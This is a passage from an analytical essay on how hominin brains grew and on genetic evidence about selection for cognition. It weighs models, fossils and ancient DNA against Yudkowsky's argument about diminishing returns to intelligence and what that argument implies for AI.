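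In Gavrilets and Vose's simulations, rivalry could enlarge brains because males competed for mates and females reproduced at a fixed rate. In the growth model, individuals compete for the energy they need to grow and reproduce. When rivals have large brains, food can become so hard to get that a female does better to reproduce early with a small brain and body. In some runs brain size rose and fell in cycles, and in others it collapsed. Moderate competition between individuals could enlarge the brain if returns to learning diminished weakly, but the females that evolved had larger brains and smaller bodies than modern humans.

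Cooperation shrinks brains because partners can rely on each other's skills. In the version that fits *Homo sapiens*, a pair's combined skill is the square root of the product of their two skills. If a female works alone and has 3 terabytes of skill instead of 4, her chance of success falls from 91% to 84%. If she has a partner with 4 terabytes, it falls only to 87%. She then loses about half as much food as she would alone, but saves just as much energy on her brain. Bodies shrink too, since one of the main reasons to grow a large body in the model is to power brain growth.

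Some animals fit this pattern. Among mole rats, naked mole rats are the most specialised cooperative breeders and have the smallest brains for their size. Across mammals, however, species in which others help to raise the young tend to have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner consider this a different kind of cooperation, because the help ends when the young grow up. Their result is therefore compatible with Isler and van Schaik's argument that shared childcare helped to meet the energy needs of large brains.

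### The best-fitting mix

González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with many mixes of challenges and compared the results with the adult brain and body sizes of *Homo sapiens*. The best fit was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperation, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. This mix produced a brain of 1.28 kg, against an observed 1.31 kg for women. Brains and bodies of human size appeared only when the returns to learning diminished only weakly.

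The 60% is the share of challenges that are ecological, not the share of brain growth they explain. If all the challenges are ecological, the model produces brains of Neanderthal size, so the social challenges in the human mix reduce brain size in the model.

The close match to adult sizes is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers could adjust three proportions, choose between two learning curves and choose how partners' skills combine, all to match two numbers. The same mix also gave childhood, adolescence and adulthood roughly the right timing, which is more impressive. But the researchers had already chosen several of the values that govern learning and maternal care so that a version with only ecological challenges would match human growth. This could have biased the comparison towards ecological causes.

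### Seven species from one model

The 2018 model gives only the end point of evolution. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), González-Forero modelled the path to it, in which small mutations gradually change how females divide their energy at each age. He obtained the approximate brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing only the mix of challenges, the returns to learning and the way partners' skills combine. The seven include *Homo ergaster*, a name some researchers use for early African *Homo erectus*.

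| Species | Returns to learning | Combined skill of partners |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | Strongly diminishing | Square root of the product |
| *Homo habilis*, *ergaster* and *erectus* | Strongly diminishing | Sum |
| *Homo heidelbergensis*, *neanderthalensis* and *sapiens* | Weakly diminishing | Square root of the product |

The share of ecological challenges also tends to be higher in later species. It is 80% for Neanderthals and 60% for *Homo sapiens*, which is why Neanderthals evolve the larger brain.

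To follow the human lineage, González-Forero let females evolve under the *afarensis* conditions and then switched to the *sapiens* conditions. Adult brains immediately grew to about 0.6 kg, close to those of *Homo habilis*, because the same genes produced a larger brain under the new conditions. Evolution then took the brain to 1.3 kg, while adult body mass rose from about 30 to 50 kg and adult skill from 2 to 4 terabytes. This would take around three million years if each mutation needed 500 generations to spread, but nobody has calibrated that figure with data, so the run does not test how fast larger brains could evolve.

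González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared these paths with fossils in 2025. The path to *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well and even includes a decrease at the end, though by only 20 g. Other paths fit badly. *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final brain sizes too early. In the run for *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles at the right value. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suspect that the sudden change of conditions and an unrealistically strong immediate response to it caused the swings.

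They also point out that returns to learning shift from strongly to weakly diminishing between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. They suggest that cumulative culture could have caused this by giving skilled individuals more to learn from others. The timing of the shift roughly agrees with Paige and Perreault's date of 600,000 years ago, which supports the model because it wasn't fitted to stone tool data. The predictions about cooperation are harder to reconcile with other evidence. In the model, early hominins get most of their food by cooperating and later ones get most of it alone, but chimpanzees vary greatly from place to place in how much they cooperate to get food.

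### How the brain grows without direct selection

A trait is under direct selection if changing it, and nothing else, changes the number of offspring. In the model, the chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant, and fertility is proportional to the number of ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg. Therefore only follicle count affects fitness directly, not brain size, body size or skill.

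Larger brains evolve anyway because development ties brain size to follicle count late in life. A mutation that directs more energy to a girl's brain leaves less for early reproduction. As an adult, she has more skill and a larger energy budget, so she can support more follicles. At one early stage of the run, genes for a larger brain at age 20 were associated with fewer follicles at age 6 but more at age 30. Selection is weaker at later ages because fewer females survive that long, but the link between brain size and follicle count becomes strong enough to make up for this. In Lande's equation, the selection gradient on brain size is zero, and the entire evolutionary increase comes from its covariance with follicle count.

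The conditions that produce larger brains work by changing this covariance. They can also change the strength of selection on follicles, but selection always favours more follicles and never acts directly on the brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel, a term that Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for a by-product of selection on something else. A spandrel can still be useful, as the brain is in this model.

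This by-product is unusual because the brain evolves through being useful. Suppose a mutation makes females 5% more skilled, which brings them more food, 2% more follicles and 2% more offspring. A biologist who recorded only skill and offspring would find selection for skill, but one who also counted follicles would find none, because more skilled females have no more offspring than other females with the same number of follicles. In the model, skill affects reproduction only through follicle count.

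González-Forero accounts for this by also calculating total selection, which includes a trait's indirect effects through development. Total selection on skill was positive throughout the run, even though the selection gradient on skill was zero. The simulated females were therefore under selection pressure for intelligence, if that pressure means how much a gain in ability raises expected reproduction.

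### Grabowski's opposite conclusion

Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, had concluded that strong direct selection enlarged the brain. Lande's equation predicts evolutionary change from selection. Grabowski used it in reverse to calculate the selection needed to produce the differences in brain and body mass between successive hominins. He took the variances and covariances from living people and chimpanzees, in whom brain and body mass are linked to a similar degree.

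Between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, average brain mass rose by almost 70% and body mass by about 30%. Selection on brain size alone was enough to explain both increases, because genes that enlarge the brain also tend to enlarge the body. On this account, the larger body was a by-product. But if early *Homo erectus* descended from the lighter *Australopithecus africanus*, selection on the brain explains only part of the increase in body mass, at least when Grabowski uses the covariances he measured directly in living people. Selection on the brain remains strong with either ancestor.

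"Strong" here describes the total selection over the whole transition, because Grabowski's formula adds up selection across all the generations. His result is therefore compatible with the very weak average pressure per generation needed to produce the fossil trend.

Two assumptions separate Grabowski's conclusion from González-Forero's. First, Grabowski included only brain and body mass, so growth caused by selection on any other trait would look like the result of selection on one of them. Costa, Rossoni and Marroig raised this problem in a comment published with his paper, citing the limb bones and pelvis as examples of omitted traits. He also omitted follicle count. If he analysed González-Forero's simulated hominins in the same way, he would have to attribute their growth to selection on brain or body mass.

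Second, Grabowski assumed that the genetic variances and covariances stayed the same for millions of years, whereas in González-Forero's model they change as the brain evolves. This also matters for Yudkowsky's argument, because if the variances and covariances never change, a unit of selection always produces the same proportional growth. Grabowski in effect assumed constant returns, so the estimates cannot show whether returns diminished.

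*Is the human chin a spandrel?*, a 2026 study of ape and human skulls, supports Grabowski. It analyzed many skull and jaw measurements together and found significant direct selection for a larger braincase. The braincase is therefore less likely to have expanded only because of selection on another part of the skull. The study does not test the link to fertility.

However, González-Forero's result does not refute Grabowski, because the model shows only that hominin brains could have grown without direct selection, not that they did. The model has no direct selection on the brain because he made survival constant and fertility depend only on follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that this is "perhaps trivial in hindsight".

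### Criticisms and replies

The anthropologist Richard McElreath, in *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018), welcomed the first version of the model because it makes precise predictions that can turn out to be wrong. He compared earlier work to studying racing cars by correlating engine size with other features, when a model of the physics is needed. He also noted that some results are sensitive to details, such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that there are few measurements of how skill increases with age. His main objection was that the model does not include culture, which is central to the cultural brain hypothesis. Weakly diminishing returns might stand for learning from others, but individuals in the model do not learn from each other.

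González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that the model must represent culture explicitly before it can make firmer predictions about culture. They describe the other simplifications as a first step. The population is entirely female and reproduces by cloning, which rules out mate choice and contests between males. The model's evidence against arms races therefore applies to competition for food, and sexual selection remains untested. The model also holds survival constant, which excludes any benefit from avoiding predators or surviving a drought. If cleverness saved lives in these ways, there would be direct selection on skill, and the brain would no longer be purely a by-product.

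They defend the focus on follicles because doctors use follicle counts to assess fertility. An earlier version of the model without this simplification also gave almost the same brain and body sizes. To support the genetic link between brains and fertility, they cite evidence that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testes, and that genes associated with skull shape are especially active in the female reproductive system. This evidence is indirect, because a gene can be active in two organs without its variants improving both, and because the link in the model comes from the extra food that skill provides.

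They also argue that their result agrees with the extended evolutionary synthesis, a school of thought that gives development a larger role in evolution. Roseman and Auerbach object that this school has contributed no formal theory and little data analysis to the study of human evolution. That objection doesn't apply to González-Forero's model, which is formal and quantitative. But one can accept the model's by-product account without accepting the extended synthesis, since Lande's standard equation already allows a trait to grow when its own gradient is zero.

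The best reply to the critics would be to compare the model with alternatives that include culture, males or variable survival. This was impractical when one run took three days, but a run now takes about four minutes. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose testing many versions against the fossils and against data on how children grow.

### What skulls would record

If the by-product account is right, brain size reflects the conditions in which hominins grew up, such as how they obtained food and how long they continued to benefit from learning, rather than selection for intelligence. Püschel and colleagues interpreted faster brain growth in later species as evidence of more intense selection, but in the model a change in the returns to learning can speed up growth while selection still acts directly only on follicles. Some growth may not even require evolution. In the model, brain size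 jumps immediately to that of *Homo habilis*, although a real jump of this kind was probably smaller.

Total selection also varied in the run that leads to *Homo sapiens*. Total selection on skill weakened as the brain doubled in size, and total selection on brain size went from mostly positive at first to slightly negative by the end. Someone who inferred the pressure for intelligence from these simulated skulls could easily conclude that it had held steady or increased, because the brain kept growing. The skulls would be a better guide to intelligence itself, since adult skill in the model is proportional to adult brain size.

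## Genetic evidence on when selection for cognition was strong

Genomes can record selection more directly than skulls. When carriers of a genetic variant leave more offspring, the variant becomes more common, and DNA from dated skeletons shows when that happened. However, while researchers have thousands of genomes from the last 10,000 years, they have only a handful from Neanderthals and other extinct hominins, and none from the time when brains first grew quickly.

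### A rising score in West Eurasia

The best-dated evidence comes from *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* by Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026). They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people.

No common genetic variant has much effect on intelligence by itself, so researchers use polygenic scores. They compare very large numbers of living people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. A person's score is the sum of the estimated effects of the variants they carry, counting each copy. For example, if each copy of one variant is associated with an extra 0.02 standard deviations on an intelligence test, and each copy of another with an extra 0.01, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.05. Real scores include hundreds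 or thousands of variants.

A rise in the average score is not yet evidence of selection. Early farmers and later steppe herders moved into Europe and mixed with the people already there. If the newcomers had higher scores, the average would have risen even if nobody's score affected their number of children. Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted this model:

score = constant + γ × date + effect of ancestry + chance

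They estimated the effect of ancestry from the genetic similarity between every pair of individuals. The estimate γ is the change over 10,000 years that ancestry cannot explain, measured in standard deviations of the score among living people. For height, a simple regression showed a very strong trend, which disappeared once the model included ancestry. To find out how large a trend could arise by chance, the researchers also repeated each test 100 times, randomly choosing the direction of each variant's effect.

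The genetic score that predicts results on intelligence tests today rose by 0.74 ± 0.12 standard deviations per 10,000 years. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63. All three also passed a test that ignored the size of each variant's effect, and another that compared the effects with separate estimates of selection on each variant. The increases depended on many regions of the genome. The signals disappeared only after the researchers removed between 449 and 1,056 of them.

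Most of the selection happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. So the pressure on these variants was not constant even within 10,000 years.

Brain volume showed no signal in any of the tests, although genetic variants for larger brains tend to be associated with longer schooling (a genetic correlation of 0.26). This resembles the hypothetical case in which cognition improved while the demands of brain tissue kept skulls the same size. The lack of a signal is also slight evidence against a recent genetic decrease in brain size.

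### What selection may have favoured

Errors in the estimated effects of genetic variants can produce a false trend. Suppose people in northern Europe stay in school longer for economic reasons. Any variant that is more common in the north will then seem to promote schooling, and if northern ancestry became more common over time, the polygenic score will rise.

Akbari and colleagues checked for this using effects estimated in East Asia, where regional differences in ancestry are unrelated to those in Europe, and effects estimated within families, which regional differences cannot distort. They ran these checks on years of schooling, for which the available studies were largest, rather than on intelligence scores. With the East Asian estimates, the increase was clear in all three tests. The family estimates gave weaker support (p-values between 0.015 and 0.029), which would not be significant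 after correction for the 34 traits tested. However, family studies are much smaller, and the two checks together make it unlikely that the trend is an artefact of ancestry.

It is much harder to say which traits selection favoured. For most of the period, nobody in these societies could read or took written tests. Variants associated with higher test results and longer schooling today also tend to be associated with less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes, and the genetic score for body fat fell by 1.04 standard deviations. If farming made storing fat less useful, the cognitive score could have risen as a by-product, through the second term in Lande's equation. Akbari and colleagues also split the genetic influences on schooling into cognitive ability and everything else that keeps people in education. They found selection on both parts but could not tell which had been under stronger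 selection.

### Comparison with the pace of brain growth

At 29 years to a generation, 10,000 years is about 345 generations, so the intelligence score rose by

0.74 / 345 = 0.0021 standard deviations per generation

This is about twenty times the long-run rate for brain size. A polygenic score consists only of genes, so its heritability is close to one, and its change per generation also measures the selection on it. Someone with a score one standard deviation above average left about 0.2% more offspring, compared with 0.02% for someone whose brain size was one standard deviation above average.

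The comparison is loose because the score only partly predicts the trait. If the score explains 5% of the variance in test results, the rise of 0.74 predicts an improvement of only 0.17 standard deviations in those results, about five times the rate for brain size. But the score misses many variants. If all the relevant variants explain 50% of the variance, and selection affected the missing ones in the same way, the improvement is 1.65 standard deviations, or 46 times the rate for brain size. Both figures assume that the variants had the same effects in a Neolithic village as they have now.

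The short interval probably inflates the comparison, as it does with fossils, because a long-run average includes any pauses and reversals. At its recent pace, the score would have risen by about 236 standard deviations over the 3.19 million years of Gingerich's fossil series, which is hard to believe. Selection on these variants was probably unusually strong in the last 10,000 years, or else often absent or reversed before then.

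Akbari and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole genome. They found hundreds of variants that recently changed their carriers' reproduction by about 0.5% or more. If selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, many variants would now be universal in some populations and absent from others, but only a handful are. Selection must therefore have changed over time, and farming may have brought more of it. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost 0% to 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%.

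John Hawks and colleagues argued in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) that human adaptation sped up as populations grew, because larger populations produce more new mutations. More mutations would give selection more genetic variation to act on, which would raise the return per unit of pressure, not the pressure itself. However, Akbari and colleagues estimate that at most a third of the variants they detected behave like new mutations that selection has favoured ever since they arose. The others appear to be older variants that became useful later, which suggests that changes in pressure mattered more.

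### Reversal in twentieth-century Iceland

Selection on the schooling score can also change direction. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated scores for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

Kong and colleagues used a national genealogy to find out why. Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and had their first child about seven months later. Men had 0.054 fewer children. When they left out children born to women aged 21 or younger and men aged 22 or younger, the score had no connection with family size, so the whole difference came from early births. Time spent in education explained only part of the effect, most of which remained after they adjusted for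 schooling.

People with high scores also live longer, which could have exaggerated the decline. Among Icelanders born before 1940, those who survived long enough to give DNA had unusually high scores for their generation. But the decline was still 0.012 per decade among people born from 1940 onwards, and a separate calculation based on family sizes and parents' ages gave 0.010.

| Measure | Period | Change per generation (standard deviations) |
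|---|---|---|
| Brain volume in fossils | Last 3.2 million years | +0.0001 |
| Intelligence score, West Eurasia | Last 10,000 years | +0.002 |
| Schooling score, Iceland | Births from 1910 to 1990 | −0.03 |

If the Icelandic and West Eurasian schooling scores are comparable, the Icelandic decline would cancel 10,000 years of West Eurasian increase in about 630 years. Kong and colleagues estimate that the decline could amount to 0.3 IQ points per decade once variants missing from the score are included. Yet measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade in the mid-twentieth century, probably because living conditions changed. Better performance is therefore a poor guide to selection, so inferring selection from improvements in ancient technology also requires caution.

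Kong and colleagues stress that the direction of selection depends on social conditions. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* lists several countries where more education is associated with larger families for one sex and smaller families for the other. These cases are a poor model for the Pleistocene because they involve modern schooling and birth control, but they show how quickly a change in society can reverse the direction of selection.

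### Evidence from other regions

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so comparing regions could show whether farming caused the rise in the cognitive scores. Little of the necessary evidence exists. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) looked for selection in 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions. It found 24 clear signals in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas, and none in South Asia or Africa.

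These differences mostly reflect how much data each region has. Even in Europe, the method would detect a variant with a 2% advantage only about half the time. Colbran and colleagues also tested groups of variants for 33 complex traits, but they do not list cognition or brain size among them. It is therefore an open question whether the cognitive scores rose outside West Eurasia.

Their results support the view that selection on individual variants is rarely steady. In Europe, selection for the ability to digest milk as an adult was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. In East Asia, selection on a gene that affects alcohol metabolism became stronger between 150 and 100 generations ago.

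### Language-related regions of the genome

Selection related to language may be much older. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, studied Human Ancestor Quickly Evolved Regions (HAQERs), which make up less than 0.1% of the genome. These regions changed rapidly after the human lineage split from chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, but before it split from Neanderthals, about 600,000 years ago. Most do not code for proteins but help control when genes are active.

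In a sample of 350 children, a general cognition score that left out HAQERs explained 3.7% of the variance in core language ability, and adding the variants in HAQERs raised this to 7.7%. These variants had no clear connection with nonverbal IQ. The sample is small, but a much larger study of families with autism also linked HAQERs to spoken language.

Casten and colleagues then calculated both parts of the score for 3,244 West Eurasians who lived between about 18,800 and 150 years ago. The HAQER part stayed flat, while the rest of the score rose. The rise is not fully independent support for Akbari and colleagues' findings, since the two studies probably share many genomes. The flat HAQER score, which is the new result, suggests that "selection for cognition" combines several pressures with different histories, and that the pressure on language may have been strong when the others were weak.

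Casten and colleagues propose that selection stopped favouring the language variants because they also enlarge the newborn's head and make birth more dangerous. Eight Neanderthal and two Denisovan genomes had above-average HAQER scores, which would fit language originating long before 100,000 years ago, the date Tattersall and colleagues suggest. This evidence is weak because the scores rely on effects measured in living people and leave out variants that only Neanderthals or Denisovans had.

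### The claim that brain genes evolved faster in humans

For the millions of years before these genomes, researchers have to compare living species. *Accelerated evolution of nervous system genes in the origin of Homo sapiens* (Dorus, Vallender and colleagues, 2004) compared 214 genes in humans, macaques, rats and mice. The proteins these genes code for had changed faster in primates than in rodents, especially if the genes were involved in brain development. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supported the work, they had also changed faster in the lineage leading to humans than in the one leading to macaques. The senior author, Bruce Lahn, concluded that selection for intelligence had been far more intense in humans than in other mammals.

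Whether brain genes sped up more than others depends on how fast the rest of the genome changed. Wang, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Rate of Evolution in Brain-Expressed Genes in Humans and Other Primates*, examined well over a thousand genes that are active in the brain. For each, they divided the rate of mutations that alter the protein by the rate of mutations that leave it unchanged. The ratio was higher in the human and chimpanzee lineages (about 0.16) than in the macaque lineage (0.13), but so was the average for the whole genome, at 0.22 in humans and 0.21 in chimpanzees, against 0.17 in macaques.

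Relative to that average, brain genes evolved no faster in humans than in the other two species, and possibly more slowly. Dorus and colleagues had used only 99 genes for comparison, and these happened to evolve slowly. The genome-wide increase may not reflect any benefit, because selection removes slightly harmful mutations less effectively in small populations, and more protein changes persist. The Scientist's *More selection for chimp genes* describes a later comparison in which selection had been more effective in chimpanzees than in humans, probably because chimpanzee populations had been larger.

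This is strong evidence against a general speed-up in brain proteins. It does not rule out selection on particular genes, or on the DNA that controls their activity, which Wang and colleagues think may matter more for the human brain. The method also could not have shown when selection was strong. Humans and macaques separated more than 20 million years ago, and ten changes in a single burst give the same count as ten spread evenly over that time.

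### ASPM and microcephalin

Lahn's group also claimed in 2005 that selection was still acting on two genes involved in brain growth, ASPM and microcephalin. Rare mutations that disable either gene cause microcephaly, in which the brain is very small. Some common versions of the genes seemed to have spread too quickly to have done so by chance alone.

Currat, Excoffier and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on "Ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM"*, showed that a growing population spread over a large area could produce the same patterns without selection. When a few people settle new territory and have many descendants there, the variants they happen to carry become common. The anthropology blog Dienekes (2007) reports that a team led by the original ASPM paper's first author tested for a link between the supposedly favoured versions and higher intelligence and found none.

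Older selection on ASPM and microcephalin is better supported, but it was not unique to humans. *Adaptive Evolution of Four Microcephaly Genes and the Evolution of Brain Size* found that both genes had been under selection across monkeys and apes. Changes in ASPM correlated with changes in newborn brain size, but changes in microcephalin had no detectable link with brain size.

### The ages of brain-related variants

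Geneticists can also estimate when a mutation arose. People who carry the same variant share some of the DNA around it, which they inherited from the first carrier. Over generations, recombination shortens the shared stretch and new mutations accumulate in it, so a short stretch with many differences indicates an old variant.

Libedinsky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits*, matched published age estimates to 33,621 genetic variants associated with differences between living people. The median age was about 500,000 years for variants linked to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and just under 300,000 years for those linked to the thickness and area of the cortex. Both groups were younger than other variants of similar frequency. *The genetic architecture of human cerebellar morphology* used the same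 procedure and also found an excess of recent mutations linked to the cerebellum.

These ages are poor evidence that selection for cognition intensified within the last half million years. A variant can exist for hundreds of thousands of years before selection favours it. The analysis also covers only variants that still differ between people, so it leaves out the most successful products of early selection, such as any mutation that enlarged the brain of *Homo erectus* and then spread to everyone.

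Selection against harmful mutations could also explain why the variants are young, since harmful variants rarely last long. Libedinsky and colleagues also found that genes that tolerate damage poorly contain younger variants than genes that tolerate it well, which fits this explanation. They accept that the variants they studied explain differences between living people rather than the evolutionary growth of the brain.

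### Periods that genomes can date

| Period | Main genetic evidence | What it can date |
|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | Genomes combined with genealogies | Changes per decade |
| Last 10,000 years | Thousands of dated genomes, mostly from West Eurasia | Changes over about 2,000 years |
| 600,000 to 10,000 years ago | A few archaic genomes and the ages of surviving variants | The origin of some variants, but rarely the selection on them |
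| 6 million to 600,000 years ago | Differences between humans and other apes | Only the total change |

The first rapid growth of the hominin brain, about two million years ago, falls in the last of these periods. Most of the later growth falls in the period listed before it. For that period, researchers can sometimes tell from genomes whether a change came before or after the split from Neanderthals, but not how strong selection was. For both phases of growth, they still have to rely on fossils, artefacts and models to reconstruct how the pressure changed.

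## What rising selection pressure does to the inference about returns

Nobody can measure how strong selection for intelligence was during either phase of rapid brain growth, but we can work out how much a rise in it would affect the inference about returns. If selection was stronger later on, each late gain in ability took more selection than the dates suggest, and returns may have fallen. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure rose but gives several reasons, some much better than others, why returns still cannot have fallen far.

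### Three histories

The rate of cognitive gain equals selection pressure multiplied by the return per unit of pressure. The table applies this to three invented histories of three million years each. Pressure, gain and return all start at 1. In any history where pressure rises, it doubles every million years.

| History | Final pressure | Final rate of gain | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pressure, steady gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
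| Rising pressure, steady gain | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Rising pressure, accelerating gain | 8 | 8 | 1 |

If ability rose at a steady rate, the fossils would look the same whether selection pressure was constant or rising. Constant pressure would imply constant returns, but an eightfold rise in pressure would imply that returns fell eightfold. If the rate of gain also rose eightfold with the pressure, returns would be constant, but anyone who assumed steady pressure would conclude that they had risen eightfold.

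If selection pressure grows exponentially while intelligence improves at a steady rate, total selection is 1.4 units in the first million years, 2.9 in the second and 5.8 in the third, with the same improvement each time. Each gain takes twice as much selection as the one before, which is the pattern of logarithmic returns. Exponentially growing pressure can therefore make even logarithmic returns look like steady progress.

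The average pressure can rise because selection for intelligence acts more often, even if it is no stronger when it does act. The essay *my thoughts on takeoff speeds* describes fitness as tracking intelligence only some of the time. If it did so 10% of the time at first and 80% of the time by the end, the average pressure would have risen eightfold.

If selection pressure doubled every million years, it would still rise too slowly to produce the tenfold pattern of the pessimistic case. Given the dates in the opening section and assuming equal cognitive gains, the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* would have taken about three times as much selection as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. For it to take ten times as much, the pressure would have had to double about every 500,000 years and rise about 140-fold overall. That is possible, since selection on the brain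 was, on long-run average, about 250 times weaker than typical selection in the wild. Of the main hypotheses, however, only a Fisherian runaway clearly implies so large a rise, and the rise would have happened much faster.

### How much room the growth curve leaves

Yudkowsky expects returns on selection to look worse than returns on time because selection pressure rose. But he thinks hominin brains grew somewhat faster than linearly, so rising pressure could explain the acceleration even if returns on selection stayed constant.

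How much selection pressure could have risen without returns falling depends on whether brain growth is measured in millilitres or percentages. On Gingerich's trend line, brains were growing about 3.5 times as fast in millilitres after three million years as at the start. Pressure could therefore have risen 3.5-fold without returns falling, but an eightfold rise would mean that returns more than halved. In percentages, growth on the trend line never accelerated, so any rise in pressure would mean a proportional fall in returns. Millilitres are the better scale if ability is proportional to brain size, as it is in González-Forero's growth model, but nobody knows whether that was true of hominins.

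Yudkowsky's reply also works much better if selection pressure rose early than if it rose late. By DeSilva and colleagues' figures, the percentage growth rate of brain size rose about twelvefold around 2.1 million years ago, so a large increase in pressure at that time would fit constant returns well. The growth rate then fell by almost half about 1.5 million years ago. If pressure doubled at that point, perhaps because culture had begun to accumulate, returns fell by almost three quarters.

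### The fixation argument

Yudkowsky's main reply comes from the mathematics of how mutations spread. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and even a helpful one usually disappears because its few carriers happen to leave no descendants. Suppose that carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as average. Then

chance of spreading to the whole population = 2s

generations needed = 2 × ln(N) / s

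where N is the size of the population. The next table applies these formulas to a population of 10,000, with 25 years to a generation. Biologists call a mutation fixed once everyone carries it.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,000 | 460,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 180,000 | 4.6 million |

If a mutation's advantage is too small, it almost never spreads, and when it does, it takes longer than the whole history of *Homo*. Yudkowsky concludes that strongly diminishing returns would have nearly stopped evolution rather than just slowing it. He thinks the return on each mutation could not have fallen far even if recent genetic change accelerated a hundredfold, a figure he attributes to Hawks and colleagues. He argues that anyone who believes in enormous recent selection should instead conclude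 that humans are vastly cleverer than chimpanzees.

One weakness is that the formulas give the minimum advantage a mutation needed but don't show how far advantages had fallen. A mutation needed an advantage of about 0.03% to become universal in the 1.7 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If the typical advantage had once been 3%, it could have shrunk a hundredfold and still been large enough.

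A more serious problem is that s measures reproduction, whereas the argument about AI is about cognition. The two are related as follows:

advantage of a mutation = its effect on ability × extra offspring per unit of ability

If the reward for ability rises, later mutations can each add less ability and still have the same selective advantage. Helpful mutations can also become rarer as minds improve, and the fixation formulas don't limit how rare they can become.

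The following invented example shows both possibilities. The ability gained equals the number of helpful mutations, times the chance that each will spread, times the effect of each.

| | Early period | Late period, smaller effects | Late period, rarer mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra offspring per unit of ability | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Effect of a helpful mutation, in units of ability | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
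| Helpful mutations per 1,000 generations | 800 | 800 | 100 |
| Advantage of each | 0.1% | 0.28% | 0.8% |
| Chance of fixation | 0.2% | 0.57% | 1.6% |
| Ability gained per 1,000 generations | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In both late periods, selection pressure is eight times as strong as before but produces the same gain, so returns have fallen eightfold. Yet each helpful mutation spreads more easily than in the early period because its advantage is larger. The fixation formulas therefore allow a large fall in returns if the pressure rose enough.

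Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He notes that returns could have diminished if small cognitive advantages brought disproportionately large reproductive advantages, and grants that this happens to some degree in runaway sexual selection, where "everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even nominally smartest". He would discount such advantages when drawing lessons for AI, because a machine predicting how proteins fold gets no disproportionate benefit from being slightly better.

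### Rivals, culture and cheaper brains

His concession applies only partly to arms races. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, knowing one extra strategy of average value gives a male almost 50% more mates, even if everyone already knows enough to survive. Mutations with very small effects on ability could then spread. But returns can fall while progress continues at the same pace only if the reward per unit of ability rises, and in this model a given lead over a rival always brings the same advantage. The reward would rise if contests became more frequent or more decisive, as they might in the denser populations that Flinn and colleagues describe.

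Culture makes the reward rise more reliably, because a slightly better memory helps more when there are a hundred techniques to learn than when there are three. Later mutations could therefore have improved memory less than earlier ones and still have spread. But someone who masters more techniques can solve more problems, so the reward is not inflated in the way that a mating advantage is. Whether returns fell depends on whether "ability" means memory or what a person can do with it, since a mutation that improves memory half as much as an earlier one may improve what a person can do by just as much or more.

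Making a larger brain easier to feed has a similar effect, which Yudkowsky does not discuss. In the earlier example, a larger brain brought 1% more offspring through better decisions but 0.8% fewer because of the food it required. If a richer diet cuts the loss to 0.3%, a mutation with half the cognitive benefit has the same net advantage of 0.2%. So returns could have fallen even if the benefits of intelligence were entirely practical and never increased.

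The hypotheses therefore differ in how far they weaken the fixation argument.

| Source of selection | Kind of benefit | What could let mutations with smaller effects spread |
|---|---|---|
| Contests with rivals | Positional | More frequent or decisive contests |
| Mate choice | Positional | A stronger preference for clever partners |
| Living in larger groups | Partly positional | More relationships to track and more rivals to outwit |
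| Culture | Mostly practical | More knowledge to learn |
| Food and climate | Practical | Harder problems or a cheaper brain |

Mate choice and rivalry pose the biggest problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because they can increase the reward for intelligence without any improvement in what people can do. Practical benefits are better evidence about problem-solving, but they don't guarantee constant returns. Correcting for changes in selection pressure can also support his argument. In González-Forero's simulated path to *Homo sapiens*, total selection on skill weakened as the brain doubled in size. If hominin history was similar, the dates make returns look lower than they were.

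### Selection on existing variants

The formula 2s applies to a new mutation that exists in a single copy. Much of evolution instead acts on variants that many individuals already carry, as in the recent rise of cognitive scores in West Eurasia. If a variant with an advantage of 0.1% is present in 1,000 copies, it has about an 86% chance of spreading through the whole population, compared with 0.2% for a single copy.

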